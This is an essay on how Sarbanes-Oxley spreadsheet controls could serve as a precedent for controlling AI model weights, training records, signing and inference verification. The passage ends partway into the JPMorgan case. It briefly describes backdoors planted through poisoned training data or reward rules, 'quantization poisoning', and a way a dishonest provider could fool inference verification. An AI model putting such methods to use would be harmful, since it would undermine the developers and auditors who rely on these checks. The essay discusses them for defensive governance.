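# Spreadsheet Controls under Sarbanes-Oxley as a Precedent for Controls on AI Model Weights and Training

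## How auditors came to control spreadsheets, and what would be controlled in an AI company

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting and auditing, in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 makes public companies responsible for the processes that produce their published accounts, as well as for the accounts themselves. In most companies, those processes ran partly through spreadsheets. From 2004, auditors pressed companies to list these spreadsheets, keep approved versions, test changes and restrict access, which few companies had done before.

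Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face similar demands over a different kind of file. A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights effectively has the model. Developers are under pressure to control who can copy the weights and how training produces them. Spreadsheet controls are a possible precedent because a general legal duty led, within a few years, to detailed controls over files that hardly anyone had thought to control. How far the precedent applies depends on what auditors asked for and what there is to control in an AI company.

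### What Section 404 requires

Section 404 divides the work between a company and its auditor. Management must assess, as of the end of each fiscal year, whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and must publish the answer in the annual report. An outside audit firm must then attest to it, which means examining the controls and giving an opinion of its own. (In 2010 Congress exempted smaller public companies from the auditor's part.)

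Internal control over financial reporting means the processes a company uses to make its published accounts reliable. The formal definition is in *AS 2201*, the current auditing standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to write the rules auditors follow. The definition covers keeping accurate records and providing assurance that the company records transactions properly and spends money only with authorisation. It also covers preventing, or detecting in a timely way, the "unauthorized acquisition, use, or disposition" of company assets where the effect on the accounts could be material.

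Roughly, an error is material if it is large enough to sway a reasonable investor. Panko (2006), in *Spreadsheets and Sarbanes-Oxley*, put the usual threshold at 5 percent of revenues. A material weakness is a control failing that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will not be prevented or detected. If a company has even one material weakness, management may not call its internal control effective and must disclose the weakness, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion.

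Under AS 2201, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether the controls could let a misstatement through, not on whether one has occurred. The absence of misstatements does not prove that a control works, so a company whose accounts are entirely correct can still have a material weakness. This way of judging controls is the part of the arrangement most worth applying to AI, where people want to find weak controls before an accident happens.

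Panko, who studies spreadsheet error at the University of Hawaii, cited a PCAOB analysis in which 12 percent of audits in 2004 and early 2005 found that the company did not control its financial reporting effectively. The research firm Glass, Lewis & Company looked at 899 disclosures of material weaknesses and found an average immediate fall of 4 percent in the share price. Another firm, ARC Morgan, found that in more than 60 percent of cases the company replaced its chief financial officer within three months. Companies with weak controls tend to have other troubles, so the last two figures probably overstate the effect of disclosure alone. Still, a finance director who read them would have listened carefully to the auditor.

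### From Auditing Standard No. 2 to AS 2201

The PCAOB adopted its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, on 9 March 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies and oversees the PCAOB, published the text in a notice, *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004). Larger companies had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, which left them about eight months.

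Auditing Standard No. 2 required the auditor to gather evidence every year on the controls over all significant accounts. It also required "walkthroughs", in which the auditor followed a transaction of each major type from its origin through the company's systems to the financial reports, using the same documents and software as the staff. Auditors who did this would eventually come across a spreadsheet.

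The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced No. 2 for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The PCAOB later renumbered it AS 2201, and has scheduled a few amendments for 15 December 2026 that will change the paragraph on planning and add a new final paragraph.

The main change since Auditing Standard No. 2 is in how auditors choose which controls to test. Under AS 2201, the auditor starts from the financial statements and works down to the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible. The auditor need not test controls whose failure could not produce such an error. A spreadsheet's importance therefore depends on where its output is used. From here on, a "critical spreadsheet" is one whose output is used in the published accounts or in another decision where an error would be serious.

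The wording of the definition of "material weakness" also changed, from "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement to "a reasonable possibility" of one. The threshold formally stayed the same, though the new phrase sounds more lenient. The PCAOB defined both phrases by reference to the same older accounting rule, and both cover the same range of probabilities.

### What "mandated" means here

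Sarbanes-Oxley does not literally mandate spreadsheet controls, although people often say it does. Section 404 as Congress passed it is two short subsections, and neither mentions spreadsheets or any other software. The word "spreadsheet" does not appear in the 216 numbered paragraphs of Auditing Standard No. 2, or in AS 2201. The SEC also issued guidance for management, but it described an evaluation that follows the guidance as only "one way to satisfy the requirement" (SEC, 2007). Because the guidance is optional, it cannot make any particular spreadsheet control compulsory, whatever it covers.

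Auditing Standard No. 2 contained a sentence on information technology that gave examples of general controls on which other controls depend: those over program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data. Panko read the standard as covering all information technology used in financial reporting, and it is hard to exclude a spreadsheet that calculates a figure in the accounts on any reading.

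In May 2005, Panko asked an online audience of about 800 financial professionals whether their firms used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, and 87.7 percent said yes. That figure may be high because the audience had chosen to attend a session on the subject, but other surveys that Panko collected had similar results.

The IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) filled in the detail by matching the PCAOB's four headings with twelve objectives from an existing catalogue of IT controls, including managing changes, managing data and ensuring systems security. Several large audit firms contributed to the document. The Institute warned that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had endorsed it, and advised companies to ask their own auditors what to cover. In July 2004 the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published equivalent guidance for spreadsheets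 alone, in a white paper that became a standard reference.

By the middle of 2005, companies were disclosing poor control of spreadsheets in their filings, and Compliance Week, a trade publication, found several examples. Sonic Solutions and Modtech Holdings each reported inadequate controls over the spreadsheets in their financial reporting. Shurgard Storage Centers disclosed a material weakness because it consolidated its accounts mainly in standard spreadsheet software not designed for the purpose. RTI International Metals reported failings in reviewing certain spreadsheets and restricting access to them.

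The PCAOB's staff explicitly addressed spreadsheets later, in guidance for auditors of smaller companies that is not a rule of the Board. *Staff Views* (2009) describes controls to make sure that such files are "adequately documented, secured, backed up, and reviewed regularly for process integrity". Possible tests include checking the formulas and who has access.

The law required an outcome, effective control, along with an assessment, an attestation and the disclosure of failures. Auditors and their advisers worked out what that meant for spreadsheets. A company that didn't follow the PricewaterhouseCoopers paper broke no law, but it had to persuade its auditor that it controlled its spreadsheets in some other way or risk an adverse opinion.

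This pressure is real but uneven. Panko found companies "widely confused" about what to do. In *Sarbanes-Oxley*, Panko and Ordway (2008) expected most firms and auditors to make vague statements about spreadsheet controls or to ignore spreadsheets entirely. Advisers also disagreed about the remedy. Hussain Hasan of the accounting firm RSM McGladrey told Compliance Week that most public companies should not use spreadsheets as their main financial tool and should move the work into systems with built-in controls. Joseph Prudente of another firm, Rothstein Kass, thought the problem with spreadsheets was "how people use them".

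### The PricewaterhouseCoopers paper

The paper is *The Use of Spreadsheets: Considerations for Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (PricewaterhouseCoopers, July 2004). It came out less than a year after a spreadsheet mistake had led the mortgage company Fannie Mae to correct its accounts by more than a billion dollars. PricewaterhouseCoopers set out a process in five steps:

1. Make an inventory of the spreadsheets in use.
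2. Evaluate each one's use (operational, analytical or financial) and its complexity (low, moderate or high).
3. Decide what level of control it needs, given its use, its complexity and how reliable its output has to be.
4. Compare the controls already in place with the necessary ones, and note the gaps.
5. Draw up a plan to close the gaps, with a person responsible and a date for each.

For the third step the firm offered a list of twelve controls to choose from.

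- Change control: someone requests a change, makes it and tests it, and an independent person signs off that it works.
- Version control: naming conventions and directory structures keep people on the current approved version.
- Access control: the company limits who may create, read, update or delete the file, and adds passwords where useful.
- Input control: staff reconcile the data in the spreadsheet with its source.
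- Security and integrity of data: locked cells and protected folders stop people from altering standing data.
- Documentation: an up-to-date description explains what the spreadsheet is for and how it works.
- Development lifecycle: complex and critical spreadsheets go through the usual stages of software development, from specification to testing and maintenance.
- Back-ups: the company copies its spreadsheets regularly.
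- Archiving: old files go to a separate place, as read-only copies.
- Logic inspection: someone other than the user or developer reviews the logic and documents the review.
- Segregation of duties, roles and procedures: the company defines who owns the spreadsheet, who uses it and who signs off.
- Overall analytics: staff check whether the results look plausible, which the firm did not consider sufficient alone.

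The list is less technical than it looks. PricewaterhouseCoopers used "version control" to mean sensible file names and folders, not the software programmers use to store every revision of a file along with its author and date. Staff had to follow these conventions themselves and could easily break them. Compliance Week reported that accounting staff often saved their own local copies for convenience, and that version control could often be enforced only by hand.

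The paper's twelve controls do not include a change log, or audit trail. This is a record of who changed what, when and why, which the person making the change cannot alter. Change control, as the firm described it, produces a sign-off but not a record of every edit, and an edit made outside the process might leave no trace. Anyone who cites the spreadsheet precedent to argue for tamper-proof logs of AI training is therefore asking for more than the paper did.

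A spreadsheet might need only some of the twelve controls. The firm matched the level of control to the spreadsheet, so a simple list of unpaid invoices needed far less control than a valuation model full of macros.

### What an AI company has in place of the spreadsheet

No single file in an AI company corresponds to the spreadsheet. A language model is a long calculation. A program takes text in as numbers, combines them with a second set of numbers, called the model weights, through multiplication and addition, and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. The weights determine what the model does, and there are often hundreds of billions of them or more. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

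An accountant can read a spreadsheet formula such as =B4*C4 and object to it. A single model weight is a number such as 0.0137, which has no meaning a reviewer could check without considering the model's billions of other weights.

Nobody types the weights in. They begin as random values and training sets them. In the simplest case the program takes a batch of example text, has the model predict each next piece, and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little that way. One such round is a gradient update. In its plainest form the rule is:

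new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the measured error would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate is a small number that scales the change made to the weight. With a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.49998. A single update can change every weight in the model, and a large training run may make hundreds of thousands of updates. In later stages of training, the measured quantity is often a reward. A rule or a second model, called a reward model, scores the model's answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

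Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training. It usually also saves the data needed to resume after a crash, which can make a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. A checkpoint is a working model, so a thief who takes one from near the end of training has most of what the finished weights would have given him.

People choose the settings of a training run, which together are called the training configuration. These are the version of the code, the data mixture (how much text or other material comes from each source), the reward rules, the learning rate, and the random seeds that fix the program's random choices. "Training artefacts" is a wider term for everything a run uses or produces apart from the final weights, including the data, code, configurations, reward models, checkpoints and logs.

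A spreadsheet holds its inputs, logic and results in one file, and one person can edit all of them. In an AI company they are separate. Engineers edit code, data and settings, and a program then writes the weights. Controls that assume a human editor, such as change requests and independent sign-off, suit what the engineers edit, but it is much less clear how they would apply to the weights.

Hasan's advice to companies that could not control a spreadsheet was to move the calculation into a better system. A frontier developer also has no equivalent option, because its model consists of the weights and cannot be moved out of them.

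### Secrecy and correctness

Spreadsheet controls guard mainly against wrong numbers, such as the errors Compliance Week collected. At Foamex, which reported $1.3 billion in revenue, a control failed to catch an improper formula, and the company misstated its inventories. At Edge Petroleum, an error in a spreadsheet used to cancel out dealings between subsidiaries caused the company to overstate the value of its property.

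Wrong numbers can be deliberate. Panko and Ordway retell the case of John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst who hid losses that reached $691.2 million. The bank calculated how much each trader stood to lose, using data that back-office staff were supposed to gather independently. Rusnak persuaded them to take the data from his own computer, where he had doctored it. A fraud like this and an honest slip in a formula are both failures of correctness, because both lead people to rely on a false figure.

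Section 404 has little to do with keeping information secret, although companies do keep unpublished results confidential. The PCAOB's definition of internal control covers the unauthorised acquisition of assets if it could have a material effect on the accounts. Stolen weights fit this definition poorly, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the accounts still balance.

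Theft is a central worry for model weights. Someone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. They can run it where the developer cannot monitor it or take it back, and they can train it further to remove its safeguards.

Weights also need to be correct, and as with spreadsheets, either tampering or a mistake can make them wrong. An insider or an intruder might tamper with the training data or a reward rule so that the model misbehaves in circumstances they choose. Or an engineer might get a reward rule wrong, and training will then push the model towards the wrong behaviour without producing an error message.

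Correctness and secrecy call for different controls. Testing a change before release protects only correctness, while capping how fast data can leave the building protects only secrecy. Access control protects correctness by restricting who can alter a file, and secrecy by restricting who can read it. Some developers give up secrecy by choice when they publish their weights for anyone to download, but they still need to know that nobody tampered with the training.

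The spreadsheet precedent is strongest on correctness, but even there accountants had an advantage over AI developers. They had a rule of thumb that an error above 5 percent of revenues was too large, which helped them decide which spreadsheets were critical and which failings were material. AI developers have no agreed number for how far a model may deviate from what they intended.

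## Listing the files and knowing which version is in use

PricewaterhouseCoopers put the inventory first in its 2004 white paper because a company cannot control a spreadsheet it does not know about. The railway company BNSF began this work in late 2004 at its auditor's urging. According to Compliance Week, the controller, Paul Bischler, and his team spent four months listing spreadsheets, checking every unique formula by hand and setting up controls. They ended up with about 100 key spreadsheets.

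Firms sought different details about each file. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a mid-sized international bank whose auditor had remarked on how far the accounts depended on complex spreadsheets. The bank sent every manager a template to fill in for each critical file, covering its name, owner, software, type of use and complexity, how often staff modified it, how many people used it and whether anyone checked its quality. AIB Capital Markets, part of the Irish bank that had owned Allfirst when John Rusnak hid his trading losses there, asked for eighteen pieces of data per file. An outside consultant then went through the answers with each business unit in a workshop (McGeady and McGouran, 2009, *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*).

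The number of files depended heavily on which spreadsheets a company counted. Panko and Ordway knew of a firm with more than 200 in its financial planning alone. In *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business*, Lemon and Ferguson (2010) described a global energy company that relied on thousands. The company, a client of their consulting firm, Protiviti, classed about 700 as critical to financial reporting and about 200 as critical to its trading operations. Bringing one file up to standard took an average of three to five days of work, so the roughly 900 critical files would have taken 2,700 to 4,500 days, or roughly 12 to 20 years for one person. At AIB Capital Markets, critical files outnumbered those in the top Sarbanes-Oxley tier by about five to one, so a list made only for Section 404 would have left out most of the files that mattered to the business.

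Nobody could be sure that a list was complete. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes how Wesleyan, a British financial services company, introduced such controls. Turner's team had managers name their own files instead of scanning the file store, which might have held several million files with only a few worth assessing. Relying on managers can also miss important files. Chambers and Hamill found several highly critical files that were on nobody's list because no one felt they owned them. Some files had become so routine that staff no longer thought of them as separate applications.

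### Deciding which files matter

PricewaterhouseCoopers classified spreadsheets by use and complexity. Operational spreadsheets tracked work, for example in a list of open claims, analytical ones supported management's decisions, and financial ones produced figures that went into the accounts. In Turner's summary of the complexity ratings, low meant a log with no formulas, moderate meant simple formulas, and high meant complex formulas, macros or links to other files. Financial spreadsheets of high complexity needed the most control.

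Wesleyan added the grades from a similar pair of scales. Staff graded each file from 1 to 3 for complexity and for materiality, meaning how much depended on the result. If the total was 5 or more, the file had to go through the stages of a proper software development process. A file that supported regulatory reports (3) but contained no formulas (1) scored only 4, so it did not have to go through that process.

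That is an odd result, and Chambers and Hamill had already objected to the thinking behind it. Their bank handled single transactions of more than €1 billion, so one wrong number in a very simple spreadsheet could lose a great deal of money. They left complexity out of their definition of a critical file. A file was critical if it fed financial or regulatory reports, supported large investments or revenue, ran a core part of the business, or went to people outside the bank. Their approach also suits AI better, because complexity hardly distinguishes one set of weights from another.

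### File names, folders and read-only copies

Once a file was on the list, staff had to know which copy to use. They usually relied on dates or version numbers in file names, on folders, and on a read-only archive. In Wesleyan's pilot projects, a surprising number of files got the worst risk rating, mainly because someone could alter them by accident and sometimes because nobody tracked versions. As a quick remedy, the owner kept an approved, read-only copy as a baseline and ran a comparison tool before the next use to see what had changed.

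An auditor could test this on a sample. The auditing standards prescribed no procedure for spreadsheets, but the obvious one is to pick a few files from the inventory, find the copy of each that produced the last quarter's figure, compare it with the approved copy in the archive, and ask for the sign-off behind every difference. The auditor can also trace a few figures in the accounts back to their spreadsheets to test whether the inventory is complete. Treasury & Risk reported that in 2010 the Institute of Internal Auditors urged companies' own auditors to review critical spreadsheets and databases every year and to treat any problem as a control weakness.

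File names are a poor guide to versions. Some of the best evidence comes from spreadsheets attached to Enron's emails, which became public after the company collapsed. Xu, Dou and colleagues (2017), in *SpreadCluster*, tested a program that grouped the versions of each spreadsheet by file name, after removing dates and version numbers. About two in five of its groupings were wrong (59.8 percent precision), and it missed about half of those it should have made (48.7 percent recall). A program that matched table headers and worksheet names did better, with 78.5 percent precision and 70.7 percent recall.

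In one series of Enron spreadsheets, an employee made the July 2000 file from the June one and changed the number of days from 30 to 31 in every formula except one. The affected row held a zero that month, so the result was still right, but the mistake stayed in later files until someone rebuilt the spreadsheet for September. The September file also had a new style of name, so anyone who found the error in July's file and searched for other versions by name would have missed the corrected one.

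### What an AI company would list

An AI company has the same problem with more kinds of file. Its inventory would need to cover at least:

- the base model, meaning the weights at the end of the first and longest stage of training, and the checkpoints saved along the way;
- fine-tuned versions, which the company has trained further for a product or a task;
- compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits (this is called quantization) so that the model is cheaper to run;
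- distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one;
- versions without safety training, often called "helpful-only", which answer requests that the released model would refuse;
- reward models;
- datasets, code and training configurations.

Each entry should also name the file from which the listed file was made, because the listed file itself may not reveal this. A distilled model has its own weights, usually far fewer than the larger model has, so comparing the two files would show no connection. Whoever makes the new file has to record its source at that time.

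AI companies can list their files more easily than accountants could in 2004, because programs create most of these files on machines the company runs or rents, and a program that saves a checkpoint can register it at the same time. The list is more likely to miss copies that engineers make by hand for experiments, which are much like the spreadsheets on accountants' hard drives.

Rating the entries by use is more useful than rating them by complexity. The rating would depend on whether customers rely on the file, whether the company trains other models from it, and how much harm a thief could do with it. A helpful-only version might belong at the top of the list even if it has no customers. Complexity is a poor scale because every set of weights is unreadable, and a reward rule only a few lines long may shape the behaviour of the whole model.

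### The EU's registry of weights

The European Union has come closest to officially requiring an inventory. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Under Appendix 4.2, these companies keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store a model's unreleased parameters, or weights, in order to account for every copy. The duty to protect the weights ends when the developer publishes them for download or securely deletes them.

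The Code is optional, as the PricewaterhouseCoopers list was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

A model is exempt from all the Code's security measures, including the registry, if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense as far as theft is concerned, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Each version is compared separately, so a company's best model may need a registry while a small distilled version of it does not. When someone publishes the weights of a stronger model, older secret models may become exempt.

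The exemption works as a criticality rating only for secrecy. A bank that relies on an exempt model still needs to know that it is running the right version. The registry is also geared towards secrecy. It covers where the weights are, but Appendix 4.2 does not require a record of which copy is approved or what each copy is for. A company could therefore keep a perfect registry and still put the wrong checkpoint into service. The registry also does not cover datasets or training configurations.

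A measure in the Code's transparency chapter requires developers to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but it does not require them to keep the earlier weights.

### How much there is to keep

Keeping old weights takes a lot of space. As an illustration, take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

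In a common set-up, a checkpoint from which training can resume needs about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training program keeps.

1,000,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 14 TB

A run that kept 100 such checkpoints would fill 1.4 petabytes. A compressed copy at half a byte per parameter would take up only 0.5 terabytes, which would make it the easiest kind to run but also the easiest to misplace. Published models are often much smaller. A catalogue page shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* lists one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes.

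A company can archive every version of a spreadsheet at almost no cost. An AI developer will more likely keep full checkpoints at intervals, keep only the weights from some other points, and delete the rest. The inventory must also record deletions, or nobody can tell a routine deletion from a lost file.

### Hashes and signatures

AI developers can tell versions of a model apart far more reliably by cryptographic hash than by file name. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two engineers can therefore check whether they have the same model by comparing hashes. Hashing a two-terabyte model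 would take about 17 minutes on a machine that processes two gigabytes a second.

Hashes would have been less useful for spreadsheets than they are for model weights. A working spreadsheet changes whenever someone enters a number, so a new hash is weak evidence of a problem. Finished weights should never change, so any difference needs an explanation.

A hash does not show who made the file. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can replace the hash printed beside it too. Model signing deals with this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works as follows:

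1. A program calculates a hash for every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and the configuration files, and writes them into a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key but cannot forge it.
3. The publisher puts the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
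4. The recipient checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If anyone has altered a file, the check fails.

The publisher has to keep the private key secret for years, but can avoid this burden by using Sigstore, a free signing system for software. The signer logs in with an ordinary online identity, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records both in a log that others can inspect (*Sentry*, 2025). The OpenSSF format also works with a private copy of Sigstore or a company's own keys, which might suit a developer who doesn't want an unannounced model to appear in a public log.

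Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has built in the OpenSSF signing format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM has signed models in its Granite family through Sigstore. To check a signature, a user specifies the IBM identity that should have signed the model.

These examples all concern models that companies distribute to others, where the danger is a tampered download. A frontier developer that keeps its weights secret could use the same tools internally, so that its servers load only files with a valid signature from the team that approves releases. That would be version control in the sense PricewaterhouseCoopers meant, except that software would enforce it instead of relying on staff to remember. There is much less public evidence of this internal use.

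### Recording how a file was made

A signature shows who vouches for a file but not how the file was made. Software companies partly address this with build provenance. A build is the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. The build system records which code went in, what steps it ran and the hash of what came out, then signs the record. A user can trace the finished program back to its source without relying on the programmer's account.

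SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known framework for such records. It groups its build requirements into levels. The lowest level requires only that a record exist, and higher levels require the build system to protect the record from the people whose code it is building.

Google (2023) argued that a training process can be treated as a build, since it also turns inputs into an output. The signed record for a model would then name the data, the code and the settings. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) drew up a fuller list, which covers nearly everything an engineer would need to repeat a training run. It includes the training scripts and the exact version of the code, the software installed on the machines, the learning rate schedule and random seeds, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the output files.

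The comparison with software weakens because a training run is hard to repeat. For some programs, an outsider can confirm the build record by running the build again and getting a file with the same hash. Training a large model again would be very expensive, and the weights would probably still differ, because thousands of chips working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding. An outsider therefore can't easily check the record of a training run against the weights, so the record's value depends on whether the system that wrote it is trustworthy.

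Adoption also lags well behind signing. According to the abstract of an October conference talk listed by OpenSSF (2026), AI models fall outside SLSA and similar frameworks. The gaps described there are fragmented records of where models came from, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and histories that could be altered without trace. Signatures do not yet fill the gap in origin records. Maruseac and colleagues described training data sources and hardware as details that OpenSSF hoped to add to its format later.

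Public models often lack even a basic record of what they came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 7.1 percent had a tag naming their training datasets, and only 29.6 percent had one naming a base model, though a model trained from scratch has none to name. Most of these models are probably hobbyists' experiments, since only 7.7 percent had even one "like" from another user. The figures are therefore weak evidence about frontier developers, but they do suggest that people rarely fill in such records when doing so is voluntary, as was the case with spreadsheets.

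### Checking which weights produced an answer

The servers may run a different file from the approved, signed one in the archive, either by mistake or because a provider quietly substitutes a compressed copy to save money. Inference is the technical term for running a finished model, and inference verification means confirming that a given piece of text came from a specific model running correctly. An auditor checking a sampled spreadsheet would similarly ask which copy produced a given figure.

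*DiFR* (2025) introduced one method. At each step a model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks a token using a random number generated from a starting value, the seed. A verifier with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can repeat the calculation and see which token should have come out at each point. Rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, so the verifier looks for more mismatches than rounding would explain. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

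Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its output text, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a loophole in them. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and hand over internal values that match.

In a 2026 draft standard, Sharif wrote that no system in commercial use signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Anthropic has since reported a prototype that does part of this, in an update to its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. These signatures show whether anything altered the text in transit, but not which weights produced it.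 The signing has caught one fault so far, which Anthropic called extremely rare and benign.

One harmless glitch is weak evidence, but it shows that the signing can catch real faults. Anthropic did not publish the prototype's false alarm rate or say how small a change in the weights it would detect. The signing is still a stricter control than anything auditors asked for with spreadsheets, where the only evidence linking a figure to the file behind it was usually someone's word. It also depends on the simpler controls, because a verifier must confirm that its own trusted copy is the approved version.

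### What a different hash means

Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. If training moves one weight from 0.5 to 0.49998 and the others by similarly small amounts, the file's hash changes completely, though the model's answers would probably be almost the same. The hash also changes completely if an attacker trains the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Nobody could tell from the hashes which change was dangerous.

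Compression makes this a common problem. Storing the weights in fewer bits changes the file, so the signature on the original doesn't cover the compressed copy that people run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The company can sign the compressed copy too, but that signature only shows who made the copy. Sharif's list of threats includes "quantization poisoning", an attack in which a model behaves badly only after someone compresses it, so tests on the original would not reveal the problem.

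A comparison tool run on Enron's June and July files would have listed the changed formulas, and a reviewer could have spotted the one that still divided by 30. The same comparison between two checkpoints of the imaginary model would list up to a trillion small differences, none of which a reader could interpret.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee quality either. If an engineer got a reward rule wrong, every copy of the finished model will have the fault and still pass verification. To find out how two versions differ in practice, the developer has to run both and compare their behavior.

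## Change control: request, test and independent sign-off

Change control is the procedure a new version of a file must go through before it replaces the approved one. PricewaterhouseCoopers's white paper listed the steps without detail, so an invented example may help.

### One formula change

A company expects to lose 2 percent of any invoice that a customer has left unpaid for more than 90 days. A spreadsheet adds up these expected losses, and the total goes into the published accounts. Each row has the amount of an invoice in column B and its age in days in column C, with this formula:

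=IF(C4>90, B4*0.02, 0)

The finance director decides that 90 days is too generous and wants to count invoices from day 61.

1. The director requests the change in writing, giving the file, the reason, the start date and the expected effect. Invoices between 61 and 90 days old come to $30 million, so the total should rise by 2 percent of that, or $600,000.
2. An analyst copies the approved file into a working folder and changes 90 to 60 in every row of the copy. Everyone else carries on with the approved file.
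3. The analyst runs both versions on last quarter's invoices. The total rises by only $590,000, so the edit must have missed something. One row, for an invoice of $500,000, still has 90 in its formula. The analyst corrects it and repeats the test.
4. A colleague who had no part in the edit checks the list of changed formulas and the test result against the request, and signs.
5. The analyst puts the new version in the approved folder as a read-only file with a new number, and moves the old one to the archive in case the company needs to go back to it.

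A rise of $590,000 looks reasonable by itself, so the analyst found the missed row only because someone had worked out the right answer beforehand. Step 4 requires a colleague because people who check their own work tend to see what they meant to type. The procedure applies to the formulas, not to the new invoices that staff enter every month.

Most companies probably did much less than this. In Panko's poll of financial professionals at an online event in May 2005, 24 percent said their firms tested almost none of the spreadsheets that were materially important to financial reporting, and 16 percent said their firms tested nearly all of them. Even that testing may not have been thorough, since only 12 percent said their firms tested every cell, and only 2 percent said they did so with more than one tester. The questions were about testing in general, but a firm that barely tested new spreadsheets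 is unlikely to have tested changed formulas more carefully. Panko described a vicious cycle in which companies that don't test never learn how many errors they have, and so see no reason to start.

### Fannie Mae's unapproved change

PricewaterhouseCoopers supported its advice with the case of an unnamed large financial institution, where an unapproved change to a spreadsheet formula contributed to a misstatement of about $1 billion. The institution was almost certainly Fannie Mae, judging by the cause, amount and timing, which all match.

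Fannie Mae published its results for the third quarter of 2003 in October and corrected them about two weeks later, because it had made a calculation error in a spreadsheet used to apply a new accounting rule, FAS 149. According to the company's statement, quoted in Mortgage Daily's *$1.2 Billion Fannie Error Helps Case for More Oversight*, the correction raised unrealised gains on securities by $1.279 billion and shareholders' equity by $1.136 billion, and left the income statement unchanged. Jayne Shontell, who ran investor relations, attributed the error to "honest mistakes made in a spreadsheet".

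The company's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, was more specific. In a letter to Fannie Mae's chairman on 24 February 2004, it described a miscalculation in a spreadsheet formula. National Mortgage News, in *ofheo ids 70 flawed accting systems at gse*, reported that an employee had changed the formula without approval. Both accounts can be true, because an employee can make an unapproved change in good faith. The regulator asked for a plan to fix the problem. It was also worried that Fannie Mae had not fully automated its accounting under the new rule and that the company might have many other systems of this kind.

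The approval was missing, and an adequate test probably was too. It is harder to say whether a reviewer would have spotted the fault, because neither the company nor the regulator seems to have published the formula. Fannie Mae did have a check that worked, but it caught the error only after investors had the wrong figures. As Pryor noted in *Fannie Mae $1.2bn honest mistake*, the company apparently found the error in the normal course of preparing its accounts for filing.

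Wall Street was relaxed about the error. National Mortgage News' *street ok with fannie snafu for now* quoted an analyst at Smith Barney who thought it had mainly damaged Fannie Mae's reputation. Another called it an embarrassment, because the company had just given investors a tutorial on its accounting that partly covered its controls. The corrected figures were better than the original ones, which no doubt helped to reassure investors. But the same lack of control could as easily have hidden a billion-dollar error in the other direction, and that possibility is what matters under the PCAOB's approach.

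### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invests the bank's spare cash, lost heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank reported a pre-tax loss of $4.4 billion from this trading for the second quarter alone, and Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* put the total at $6 billion. The bank published a management task force's report on the losses in January 2013. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013) reprints the report's main passages about the spreadsheet.

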